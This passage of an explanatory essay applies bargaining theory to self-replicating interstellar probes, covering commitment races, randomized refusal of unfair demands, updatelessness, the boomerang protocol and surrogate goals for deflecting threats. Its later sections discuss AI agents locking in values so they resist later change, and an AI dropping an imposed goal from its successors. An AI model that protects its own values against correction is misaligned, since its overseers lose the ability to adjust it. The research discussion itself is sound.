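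A policy meant to draw afresh at each meeting could, through a builder's mistake, draw the same way everywhere. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by running a fixed procedure on a starting value. If the builder copies that value along with the rest of the seed, all the copies can produce the same sequence. Drawing from a local physical source, such as radioactive decay, avoids this.

The builder's judgement is probably a larger source of correlation than a random draw. If a builder underestimates *q* and locks in Dare, it repeats that mistake in every system its seeds reach, whereas a thousand separate builders would make different mistakes.

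Copying may not be perfect, though. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers copying errors large enough to produce a population that no longer recognises its parent probes as "self" and consumes them as a resource. Errors would make the copies' policies less alike, so a single bad policy would be less likely to be shared by all of them, but a lineage could also fight its own descendants, with both sides holding versions of the same demand. Error correction makes such a split less likely, but it also preserves a bad policy exactly.

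### What a builder could know before launch

The model turns on *r* and *q*, and a builder has very different evidence about them depending on who its counterparts are.

Rival builders who start from the same planet can watch each other. Sandberg finds that if each of two groups sees everything the other does, the one with more resources wins outright by sending probes of the same mass to the same places at higher speed. The poorer group can concentrate its resources on sending faster probes to a few targets, but a rival that sees this can match it. The poorer group may therefore do better to launch early and in secret, and Sandberg expects hidden information and randomised strategies to matter a great deal.

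If a builder launches openly and proves what its seed is bound to do, its rival can still adapt its own seeds before launching them. For this purpose *r* is close to 1, even if every seed is frozen after launch. The first builder to commit visibly gets its preferred outcome, much as in the race on Earth. A secret launch gives up this advantage, because the rival designs its seeds without knowing what they will meet. If both launch secretly, both may lock in Dare. A visible launch alone doesn't secure the advantage either, because it doesn't prove which policy is on board.

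Rivals from the same origin have time to talk before they launch, because a faster probe often makes up for the delay in launching it. Sandberg calculates that on a trip of a billion light-years, going faster by one billionth of light speed justifies waiting a year. He also warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances and that missing or bad ground rules could cause major waste, so rivals have a reason to talk before launch. But a builder can announce a binding demand today and launch later, so waiting to launch does not by itself end the commitment race.

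Builders from different origins may never have had the chance to watch each other. *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) considers a mixed case, in which a young civilisation can already see another one expanding at a cosmological distance. The young civilisation can adapt its seeds to what it sees, and the older one may not know that it exists. But the young civilisation sees only how fast the other is spreading, which reveals little about how the other bargains. The older builder could broadcast its policy ahead of its seeds. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a message sent a billion light-years at the same time as a 0.99c seed arrives about ten million years before it. A stranger might not believe the message, or might refuse to listen. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may close its information channels to show that others cannot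 influence it, and that this is risky because the other side might do the same.

*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, studies a related uncertainty in security problems on Earth. A leader commits to a strategy without knowing whether the follower can observe it before acting, and that uncertainty is modeled as part of the game. This follower is the closest published analogue to a counterpart that may or may not respond, but it can still choose sensibly when it hasn't seen the commitment, whereas a frozen seed may be unable to choose even if it sees everything.

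A builder has no sample of seeds from which to estimate *r* or *q* for true strangers. Guessing the two separately and putting the guesses into the formula would be a mistake. Suppose the builder thinks two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the first, 90% of counterparts can respond and only 10% of the frozen ones dare. In the second, 10% can respond and 90% of the frozen ones dare. Both averages are 50%, and at those values locking in Dare and locking in Swerve are equally good. But Dare is better by 3.68 in the first universe and worse by 7.52 in the second, so on average it is worse by 1.92.

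The two numbers could well be linked in this way, because a strong race would push builders both to freeze their seeds and to freeze them on Dare. A builder persuaded by the argument for Dare also has some evidence that it persuaded other builders.

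## Would better reasoning keep seeds out of the race?

Locking in Dare is worthwhile only if enough counterparts give way, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sensible ones wouldn't. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. He distrusts any argument where two highly intelligent agents understand each other but the first to commit gets nine tenths of the gains. He distrusts it even more if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

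His test case is the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter puts up $10, a Proposer offers the Responder part of it, and the Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. On the standard account of rational choice, the Responder should accept even $1, and a Proposer who knows this will offer $1. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, objects that a Proposer who can predict the Responder will fit the offer to the Responder's policy, so the Responder should choose a policy partly based on the offers it will attract.

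That alone doesn't end the race. A Responder who predictably refuses anything under $9 would get $9 out of a Proposer who reasons in the standard way. If both players choose their policies with this in mind, each again wants to fix its own before the other does. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution but suggests an informal one in which the Responder refuses low offers only some of the time.

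### Refusing unfair offers at random

Suppose the Responder thinks an even split is fair. If it refused everything below $5, it would get nothing from a Proposer whose idea of fairness differed from its own by a cent. If it accepted everything, it would invite offers of $1. Yudkowsky's Responder instead accepts an offer of *q* dollars, when *q* is below 5, with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

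Without the exponent, the Proposer would average exactly $5 whatever it offered. The exponent lowers *p* slightly, so the Proposer does a little worse by offering less. The Responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time and $1 about 55% of the time, so the Proposer averages just under $5 either way.

Yudkowsky applies the same rule to a machine that refuses anything under $9. If somebody designed the machine, a Proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. The condition matters because a designer who profits from stubborn machines has a reason to build them, whereas it makes no sense to turn down a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. A frozen seed is such a machine, so under this rule a flexible seed should resist it some of the time, even though resisting can't change the frozen seed's behavior.

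The rule would help the two fair-minded agents who fought because one used the Nash solution and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky. The second agent thinks 5 of the 10 units is fair to the first, but the first asks for 6.67. If the second accepts with probability just under 5/6.67, or 0.75, the first averages just under 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more. The second averages about 2.5. Both do better than if they always fought, but about a quarter of their meetings still end in conflict. If the second agent makes the offer instead, it asks for 5 where the first thinks 3.33 is fair, and the first refuses about a third of the time.

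The parties can't remove this remainder by trying again after a refusal, because the first party would then lose nothing by opening with 6.67. Yudkowsky accepts the loss. He proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give the parties no reason to misreport what they want.

These figures assume that conflict is worth 0 to the party making the demand. If it is worth *W*, the fair outcome is worth *F* and the demand would bring *D*, the Responder has to accept with probability just under

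(*F* − *W*) / (*D* − *W*).

In the earlier game of Chicken, *F* is 3, *D* is 5 and *W* is −9. A flexible seed that meets a frozen Dare should therefore swerve with probability just under 12/14 and fight about one time in seven. It would need to fight about one time in 52 if war were worth −99, and about two times in five if war were worth 0.

### Refusal between builders who cannot talk

This rule works without messages, which makes it promising for seeds. Suppose every flexible seed follows it, and that two flexible seeds share a system and get 3 each. A seed frozen on Dare then averages just under 3 against flexible seeds and gets −9 against others like itself, so a builder never gains by freezing its seed on Dare. If flexible seeds always gave way instead, one builder in six would freeze its seed.

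But refusal deters only builders that expect it before they launch. If a seed launches already committed to Dare, a flexible seed that refuses to swerve one time in seven gets an average payoff of about −0.43, compared with 1 if it always swerves.

Builders also have a reason to leave refusing to others. A flexible seed that always swerves does better than a refuser when it meets a frozen Dare and equally well otherwise, while every builder benefits from deterrence. If half of all flexible seeds always swerved, the other half would have to fight two times in seven to make Dare unprofitable. Yudkowsky gives a similar example. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the Proposer an average of $4.90. If more than one Responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts $3 with probability 90%, offering $3 pays better than offering $5.

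He suspects that this may be why people refuse more often than his rule requires. In one set of experimental results he quotes, Responders accepted offers of $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. Proposers therefore averaged $4.80 from offering $5, $4.74 from offering $4, and only $1.80 from offering $1. About 85% of Proposers offer at least $4. Responders are far more willing to accept $2 when the experimenter forbids higher offers, so they seem to be reacting to the Proposer's choice and not just to the amount.

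This is good evidence that refusal can discourage greedy demands between strangers who play once. But the strangers were all human, with a lifetime's experience of what other people consider fair. Builders from one planet might share that background, but builders who evolved around different stars might not, and their disagreements about fairness could be much larger than the one between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

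Copying multiplies the remaining conflicts. If two lineages have the same disagreement at 1,000 systems and each meeting has a one-in-four chance of war, they can expect about 250 wars.

### Why skill elsewhere may not help

Kokotajlo agrees with much of Yudkowsky's objection. He doesn't count an agent that sometimes refuses a credible threat as a consequentialist, since refusing makes the immediate outcome worse, and he thinks agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these cases well. But he worries about the AIs that people will actually build. The standard accounts of rationality that an expert would use tell an agent to choose its best response to what others do, which works well in many situations. An AI might adopt this way of thinking early and get caught in a race before replacing it.

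He also doubts that any simple algorithm solves the problem when many different agents meet, learn about each other and modify themselves. He thinks the best 10% of humans, or perhaps even 90%, might outperform every decision procedure of the kind theorists have proposed, although he hopes this is wrong. He suggests less tidy defences, such as training an agent to recognise exploitation and avoid anything that resembles it. He also suggests that an agent keep learning about the world but put off detailed thought about what hostile agents might do until it has found a bargaining method with good properties. A flexible seed could continue this work in flight, but the builder of a frozen seed has to finish it before launch.

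Kokotajlo expects AIs to handle such conflicts better than humans do, but he still treats the problem as one of his top priorities. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. However, he thinks the usual arguments justify less confidence than people place in them.

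One such argument starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. Advanced AIs could probably solve it by each promising to cooperate if the other does. But two seeds claiming the same system disagree about which outcome to reach, whereas players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would both accept mutual cooperation and need only a way to reach it. Greater intelligence gives the seeds better ways to keep an agreement, but it doesn't settle whose terms they should agree on.

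Insisting on a fair share and punishing larger demands in proportion can prevent conflict if almost every capable agent adopts the same policy, or if the counterpart adapts to it. DiGiovanni thinks neither is safe to assume. Agents may have to commit before they become very capable. Two agents that accept the same theory of rational choice can still model a situation differently or give weight to different evidence. And since the best way to bargain depends on the other party, agents with different histories may learn different methods. The counterpart may not adapt either, because an agent that refuses to let others influence its demand should expect some of them to have refused too, for the same reason.

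These doubts are strongest for seeds from separate origins. Builders on one planet can study the same arguments, so they are more likely to converge.

DiGiovanni also argues against leaving the problem to later, more capable AIs, because humans or early AIs might make bad commitments that their successors inherit. A frozen seed inherits its builder's commitments in the same way.

### Updatelessness

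Some theorists expect advanced agents to escape commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before its evidence came in, and follows it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Paying loses you money once you have seen heads, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent pays without having made a commitment, because it still judges the choice by its prior, the beliefs it started with.

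Such an agent doesn't need to hurry, because it can study its counterpart for as long as it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start.

In the forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the researcher Martín Soto argues that updatelessness moves the race to the choice of starting beliefs. Yudkowsky commented that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but his point concerns when an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. Whether avoiding a war is worth the risk of exploitation depends on what the agent believed at the start, so no rule settles the question for every agent.

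In the model of launched seeds, updateless reasoning can lead both seeds to dare. Suppose a builder believes at launch that half of all counterparts can still respond at contact, and that only 10% of the rest, which are frozen, dare. Locking in Dare then has an average payoff of 4.3, compared with 3.8 for deciding at contact, so an updateless seed dares. If it meets another updateless seed whose builder held the same beliefs, both dare and each gets −9, although neither builder reasoned badly given its beliefs at launch.

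Now suppose the other builder believes that 30% of frozen counterparts dare. That builder expects an average of 3.4 from deciding at contact and 2.9 from Dare, so its seed swerves and gets 1, while the more optimistic builder's seed gets 5. The advantage that previously went to the side that committed first now goes to the side with more optimistic starting beliefs.

DiGiovanni likewise argues that if two updateless agents each keep the other's demand from affecting their own, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. He grants that updatelessness can correct some mistakes. An agent that committed to one standard of fairness because it had never thought of another could later act on what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. This would help a seed that can reconsider its policy in flight, but not one that can only execute a fixed rule.

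One reader of Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent lets its actions depend on anything it works out by thinking and ignores only what it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replied that others might still gain by refusing to let their own reasoning influence them. Builders who have never observed each other can only reason about each other, so the compromise doesn't protect them unless the others adopt it too.

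Soto also questions whether more intelligence will generally help. Improving at Go helps a machine beat humans but not copies of itself. Bargaining is like playing a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more for themselves. Cooperation may still improve faster than trickery, but that is a further assumption. Soto thinks it is unlikely (less than 50%) that most superintelligences can easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

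Competition might weed out agents that bet everything on their starting beliefs, since some of those bets end in ruinous conflict. It might also weed out agents that always adapt, because bullies take their resources. Soto thinks it is unclear which effect would win, including in encounters between galaxies. Either way, selection works only after many encounters, so it cannot protect the first seeds to meet.

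### Commitments that come back

The boomerang protocol changes how commitments work, not how agents reason. The name refers to a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window and gets one chance to catch it as it flies back.

All parties make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. A commitment binds only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each party sends the system its final decision to keep or revoke the commitment, scrambled so that nobody can read it until the party reveals it afterwards. A party whose deadline comes later can make its decision depend on what the earlier party decides.

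Suppose Alice commits to Dare one second into a game, Bob does the same a second later without having seen her move, and the delay is one minute. Normally they would crash, but here Bob has time to notice the clash and decide to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She does, so Bob swerves. Decisions about revoking must stay secret because, if Alice could prove immediately that she would never revoke, both would race to prove the same. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. It doesn't force Bob to back down, but it lets him do so safely and makes it natural to expect that he will.

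Another rule lets Alice and Bob improve on a hasty result. Bob can propose a deal that is better for both, such as stopping the cars and paying Alice a little, and let Alice revoke her commitment on condition that he keeps his side.

The protocol's designer considers adoption the hardest part, since an agent can defeat the protocol by making a binding commitment elsewhere. Adoption might be manageable for builders on one planet, but they would also need the shared system to check that each seed carries the policy its builder registered.

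Builders who can't communicate have no shared system and may not even agree on the order of events. If no signal could pass from one launch to the other, then under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. Even if the builders had agreed on a system in advance, a commitment might have to stay revocable for centuries until news of it reached the other side.

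A builder could put the delay in the seed itself, so that its demand becomes binding only some time after contact. Two such seeds could compare demands, and one could back down according to a convention, such as yielding to whichever reached the system first. But both builders would need to have chosen the same convention, and a rival that sent a seed with no delay would get whatever it demanded.

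### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers distant AIs that have no channel between them and learn about each other only by simulation. The post argues that such agents are under little time pressure. An agent's main deadline comes when it simulates its counterpart in enough detail to see what the counterpart has committed to, and it can think for as long as it likes before doing so. Once it has thought the problem through, it should commit to a reasonable demand and to a punishment that grows with any overlap between the two sides' demands.

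In the post's example, two sides divide a pie, and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, until both sides are left with 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie, and neither starts a war.

Larger overlaps between the demands would leave both sides with much less. If both sides demanded 60%, as in DiGiovanni's example of the two successors, and each tolerated the other getting only the remaining 40%, the same rule would leave each side with 20%. If each demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The proposal therefore limits the damage only if each side guesses roughly what the other will consider reasonable. The two seeds would also have to be able to destroy part of a system without setting off a wider fight.

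On 13 April 2025 the post's author gave the idea a 75% chance of working, assuming that agents can avoid imagining each other too accurately before they commit. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any counterpart that bound itself irrevocably without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage anyone who didn't know about it. But if agents adopt it, binding oneself without knowing about it becomes a winning strategy, and the race may start again. The author still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

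The exception is especially tempting for seeds. A flexible seed that meets a frozen one from 1,000 light-years away may be able to show that no message about its own policy could have reached the other builder before launch, so fighting seems pointless. But the other builder could have predicted the exception without any message and launched Dare because of it. The frozen seed carries no trustworthy record of what its builder foresaw, so the flexible seed can't rule this out.

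A reader of the post argued that refusal is aimed at the decision to build an unyielding agent, not at the agent itself. If most unyielding agents are built by someone hoping to profit from them, others should learn to suspect them all and refuse. The post's author came to think this might be a better account than the original, but also became less certain that races end fairly. Between strangers, refusal works only if each builder can predict, from reasoning alone, that the seeds it will never see before launch are willing to refuse.

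## How does a surrogate goal make a threat harmless?

Refusing unfair demands can make threats rarer, but a seed that refuses a threat it failed to deter still suffers the harm. A surrogate goal is meant to make that harm fall on something the builder doesn't care about. A threatener can win the same concessions by threatening the surrogate, and when the seed refuses, the builder loses nothing.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in his 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly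 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because by her new values the sphere would be a catastrophe. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she is still alive.

Yudkowsky independently reached a similar idea. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article about keeping AI designs far from outcomes worse than death, he considers an AI with the utility function *U* = *V* + *W*, which gives its payoff for each outcome. *V* stands for what humans really value, and *W* makes the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string. *W* would also help if a hardware fault reversed the AI's goals, since the AI would fill the universe with harmless bits of paper. Yudkowsky concluded that this would fail because the AI would get rid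 of *W*, but Baumann thinks this objection can be answered.

### What the threatener must not lose

Much of Baumann's post is about what might keep Bob from switching to the sphere, or make the switch expensive for Alice.

The new goal should not interfere with Alice's other goals while nobody is threatening her. Platinum spheres of that exact size don't occur in nature, so she can normally ignore them. A neater version is a dormant goal, which makes her care about spheres only if someone creates them to carry out a threat. But she then needs a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann expects it to be quite difficult to tell them apart from offers of trade.

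The new goal should also be independent of her old ones. "Prevent murder" would be a bad choice because a death threat would target both goals. Even with independent goals, Bob might threaten Alice's life and the sphere together to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests a goal with no upper limit, such as one where larger spheres are worse. Bob can then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere.

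Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before. She still values her life and responds as she always would have, so in this case the change neither helps nor hurts her.

The condition with the widest consequences is Baumann's threatener-neutrality, which means that threatening Alice should be as attractive after the change as before. If the change makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish people for making it. They would aim the punishment at Alice's life, because that is what she cares about when she decides whether to change. Committing never to give in carries this risk because it leaves Bob worse off. If the change makes threats more profitable, Alice will face more of them and lose more money. So the ideal surrogate goal leaves Bob's prospects unchanged and alters only what happens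 when a threat fails.

It is hard to keep a surrogate goal about as easy to attack as the real goal for long. If the surrogate goal involves platinum, for example, the metal might become cheap as mining improves, or scarce because industry uses it all, and it will cost some threateners more than others. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a surrogate goal to suit the circumstances, so that the two goals are always about equally easy to attack.

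### Concession equivalence

CLR's 2026 research agenda makes this condition more precise. DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as a threatener's claim that, unless the target concedes, it will cause an outcome that is bad for the threatener but harmless to the target's original goals. The target's policy is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goals that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. One way to produce this behaviour is to give the agent a surrogate goal, so that it really does dislike the outcome.

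The slight difference in cost gives the threatener a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses a version in which both threats cost the same, so the threatener is indifferent between them and might well keep threatening the real goal.

Suppose a counterpart demands 3 units of some resource from a seed. Carrying out the ordinary threat would destroy 10 units that the builder values and cost the threatener 1. Carrying out the surrogate threat would destroy nothing that the builder values and cost the threatener 0.9. The seed gives in to ordinary threats 70% of the time, so the threatener's average payoff from one is

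0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8

and the builder's average loss is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. The table compares this with two ways the seed might respond to surrogate threats.

| Threat | Seed gives in | Threatener's average payoff | Builder's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 1.80 | 5.1 |
| Surrogate | 70% | 1.83 | 2.1 |
| Surrogate | 40% | 0.66 | 1.2 |

If the seed gives in to both threats equally often, the threatener gains 0.03 by switching to the surrogate threat, and the builder's average loss falls from 5.1 to 2.1. The remaining 2.1 is what the seed hands over when it gives in. Baumann stresses that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent this kind of loss, though a builder can combine it with other defences against extortion.

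The outcome in the last row would never happen, even though it looks best for the builder. If the seed gives in to surrogate threats only 40% of the time, the threatener does much better with the ordinary threat and goes back to it, and the builder's loss returns to 5.1. In this example, the seed must give in to surrogate threats at least 69.2% of the time to keep the threatener using them. A seed that refuses more often than that, because surrogate threats can't really hurt its builder, destroys the protection.

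The discount can also leave the builder worse off, but only if the seed gives in to threats between about 23% and 25% of the time. Suppose it gives in to either kind 24% of the time. An ordinary threat would lose the threatener 0.04 on average, so it wouldn't make one. With the discount, a surrogate threat gains it about 0.04, so the builder now loses 0.72 on average instead of nothing. The range narrows as the discount shrinks. DiGiovanni therefore calls the surrogate goal an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

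### When the builder doesn't know the threatener's costs

The example assumes that the builder knows how hard each threat would be for the threatener to carry out. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that this is rarely true. The threatener may have private information that makes the real goal the better target, even when the builder's information suggests that the surrogate goal is. The builder can allow for this possibility by making surrogate threats easier to carry out, but that weakens its bargaining position.

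Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, put this trade-off into a model. Let *θ*O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and *θ*S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. Both are normally negative, and only the threatener knows them. It threatens the surrogate goal whenever *θ*S is higher than *θ*O. If *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat and *T* is the harm this would do to the original goal, the surrogate goal saves the builder, on average,

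*p* × *T* × P(*θ*S > *θ*O).

To find the cost, Baumann treats the size of the concession as a bargain and applies the Nash solution. Write *k* for the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. If the parties don't agree, the target loses *kT* and the threatener loses *kC*, where *C* is its cost of carrying out the threat. A concession of *R* therefore leaves the target better off by *kT* − *R* and the threatener by *kC* + *R*. The product of these gains is largest at

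*R* = *k*(*T* − *C*)/2.

The concession thus rises by *k*/2 for each unit by which *θ*S exceeds *θ*O. The average extra concession is *k*/2 times the average of *θ*S − *θ*O, with negative differences counted as zero.

Baumann then assumes that both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the surrogate threat's payoff is higher by *μ* on average. The table uses his formulas with the illustrative values *T* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 1.

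| *μ* | Threatener picks the surrogate | Harm avoided | Extra concessions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.76 | 1.03 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.95 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

When the costs are the same on average, half of threateners still target the real goal. Getting nearly all of them to target the surrogate takes a large discount, and past some point the builder loses more through concessions than it saves. Baumann concludes that the loss cannot be made arbitrarily small while threateners pick the surrogate most of the time.

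If *T* were 1 instead of 10, every row of the table would show a net loss. Baumann says that for some values no surrogate goal may be worth adopting. In his normal-distribution example, though, some surrogate goal always brings a tiny gain, but it is so hard to attack that threateners almost never choose it, so it gives almost no protection. He still finds it plausible that a surrogate goal is worth adopting when the threatened harm is very large, which presumably includes destroying a star system.

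### When the threatener doesn't know the seed

The threatener may also be unsure how much the seed cares about either goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) gives each goal a vulnerability, which reflects how much the target cares about it, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and whether others would punish it. The threatener only has estimates, *X*i for the initial goal and *X*s for the surrogate. If *U*(*x*) is its payoff from threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*, it threatens the surrogate when the average of *U*(*X*s) is higher than the average of *U*(*X*i).

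If the threatener's payoff rises in proportion to vulnerability, the surrogate goal only has to look slightly more vulnerable on average than the real goal to draw the threat. But if lower-than-expected vulnerability hurts the threatener more than an equal amount of extra vulnerability helps it, the threatener will prefer to target the goal it understands better.

Baumann illustrates this with lognormal estimates, meaning that the logarithm of the vulnerability follows a normal distribution. Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the initial goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate has a standard deviation of *σ* on the logarithmic scale. With *σ* = 1, the true figure could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than the middle estimate. Baumann's conditions then imply that if *U* is the square root of vulnerability, the threatener's average estimate for the surrogate must be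 about 1.28 times the vulnerability of the initial goal when *σ* is 1, and 2.7 times when *σ* is 2. If *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*, which makes an almost invulnerable target a disaster for the threatener, the factors are 2.7 and about 55.

The effect can go the other way. A threatener whose payoff rises faster than vulnerability is risk-seeking, so it might pick the surrogate even if the surrogate looks no more vulnerable on average. Baumann says it isn't clear that real payoffs would make the trade-off severe.

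For a seed meeting a stranger, though, *σ* is probably large. Any counterpart can guess that a seed needs matter and energy and doesn't want to be destroyed, but has no reason to expect the seed to care about platinum spheres. Baumann thinks the target can mostly influence how vulnerable the surrogate looks on average, and has less control over the threatener's uncertainty. A builder would then have to make the seed easier to extort to offset the stranger's caution.

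### Objections

A surrogate goal can only redirect harm that the other side would do for the sake of the threat. If the threatener also benefits from the destruction, it loses less by carrying out the ordinary threat. In the worked example, a benefit of more than 0.1 makes that loss smaller than the loss from carrying out the surrogate threat. The builder could respond by reducing the threatener's loss from the surrogate threat further. But a threatener that gains more than 1 from the destruction would cause it without demanding anything, and no surrogate goal can stop that.

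Surrogate goals therefore don't help with some of the fights that seeds might have. Of the three frozen policies compared earlier, only the one that punishes refusal does damage that is useful purely as a threat. If two seeds fight because each claims 60% of a system, both want the disputed matter, and neither can get it by making a platinum sphere. Other safe Pareto improvements might help there, such as an agreement to honour the result of a simulated war.

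A threatener may also ignore the surrogate goal because it doesn't understand or believe in it. With a concession-equivalent policy, the builder then gets what it would have got anyway. *Implementing surrogate goals* describes another option, making the agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats. In the worked example, suppose making either threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, and the seed gives in to surrogate threats 70% of the time but to ordinary ones only 60%. The threatener gets 1.8 from the surrogate threat and 1.4 from the ordinary one, so it switches without a discount. If it ignores the surrogate, however, the builder's average loss rises from 5.1 to 5.8. This option looks risky for a seed, because a counterpart that launched with a fixed list of threats can't switch even if it would gain by switching.

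Yudkowsky objects in the Arbital article that the dreaded event would happen only because the AI's values single it out, so the AI has a reason to leave *W* out of any successor it builds. Baumann adds that the agent might protect the sphere with a second surrogate goal, which could lead to a third.

The worked example suggests that the seed would be more tempted to add a second surrogate goal than to delete the first. By the seed's modified values, an executed surrogate threat is as bad as losing 10, so it expects to lose 5.1 whichever threat it faces. If it deletes the surrogate goal, the threatener goes back to the real threat and the expected loss is still 5.1. But if it adds a second surrogate that it doesn't yet care about, its expected loss by its current values falls to 2.1. The seed is therefore tempted to add another layer whenever threats are likely, but to delete the surrogate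 goal mainly where that would remove the danger altogether, as with Yudkowsky's hardware fault.

Extra layers of surrogate goals need not hurt the builder. The seed still has all of the builder's goals, so anything worthless to the seed is worthless to the builder too. But a threatener may lose track of what the seed currently cares about and go back to threatening the goals it can be sure of.

Baumann suggests locking in the new values, for example by making the agent care about keeping them. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this, and that forbidding all changes might also block good ones. An updateless agent may not need to lock in values. If it sees that the best policy is to take sphere threats seriously, it can follow that policy without adopting a new value that it would have to protect.

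Finally, a builder may struggle to say what will be worthless in places it has never seen. A threatener at a contested system might make its platinum sphere out of metal that would otherwise have gone to the seed. The builder's values might also change, so that its descendants care about something it considered worthless.

One response is Baumann's idea of an indirect surrogate goal, where the agent cares about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out all the details. Baumann notes that nobody can threaten an undefined goal, so the threatener must also be able to work out what the surrogate goal is. Another variant leaves a margin for error by choosing an outcome that the builder would like, so that executing a threat does some good. The agent would then have to dislike the outcome only when it results from a threat, or it would work against its builder when there is no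 threat. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a version that needs no invented object. Surrogate goals had first struck him as crazy, but he came to find them more plausible. He compared his version to a bounty: if someone convincingly shows that a threat against him would have worked, he gives them slightly more than they would have gained by making it. He thought it would be incredibly complicated to work out whether this succeeds. A seed offering such a bounty would need a counterpart that can prove what it would have done, which would be hard for a stranger.

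### What a stranger could threaten

Nobody has designed a surrogate goal for a seed, so what follows is inferred from these conditions and assumes a counterpart that can still choose its threats at contact.

The counterpart first has to find out that the goal exists. Baumann observed in a 2018 post that people learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. A good surrogate goal does not interfere with an agent's ordinary activities, so it does not show in its behaviour. An observer would see a seed mining, copying itself and avoiding damage, and would threaten those activities.

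Yudkowsky's remedy for his own version may help here, although he proposed it for a different reason. He suggested choosing an event that would otherwise happen at least once, and giving it a low enough weight that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent it. A stranger could see that effort, though a clever one might still suspect that it was staged. The seed would also have to keep spending resources on it for as long as it needs to be believed. Alternatively, the seed could let the counterpart read its code or accurately simulate it. Baumann hopes that advanced AI will make this kind of checking possible.

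The threatener must strongly believe that the surrogate goal is real before it will switch to the surrogate threat. In the worked example, let *g* be the probability it assigns to the goal being real. If the goal is real, the seed gives in 70% of the time. If it is fake, the seed never gives in, and the threatener gains nothing but still bears the cost of the threat. When the surrogate threat costs 0.9, the threatener switches only if *g* is above about 98.9%. A cost of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 93.9%, and a cost of zero lowers it to 85.7%. Reducing the cost can therefore make up for only a little doubt.

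The counterpart must also be able to carry out the surrogate threat with the resources it has at contact. Baumann's platinum sphere would weigh about 880 kilograms. A settled industry could probably produce that much platinum, but a newly landed seed might not be able to for years, though either could still wreck the other's equipment.

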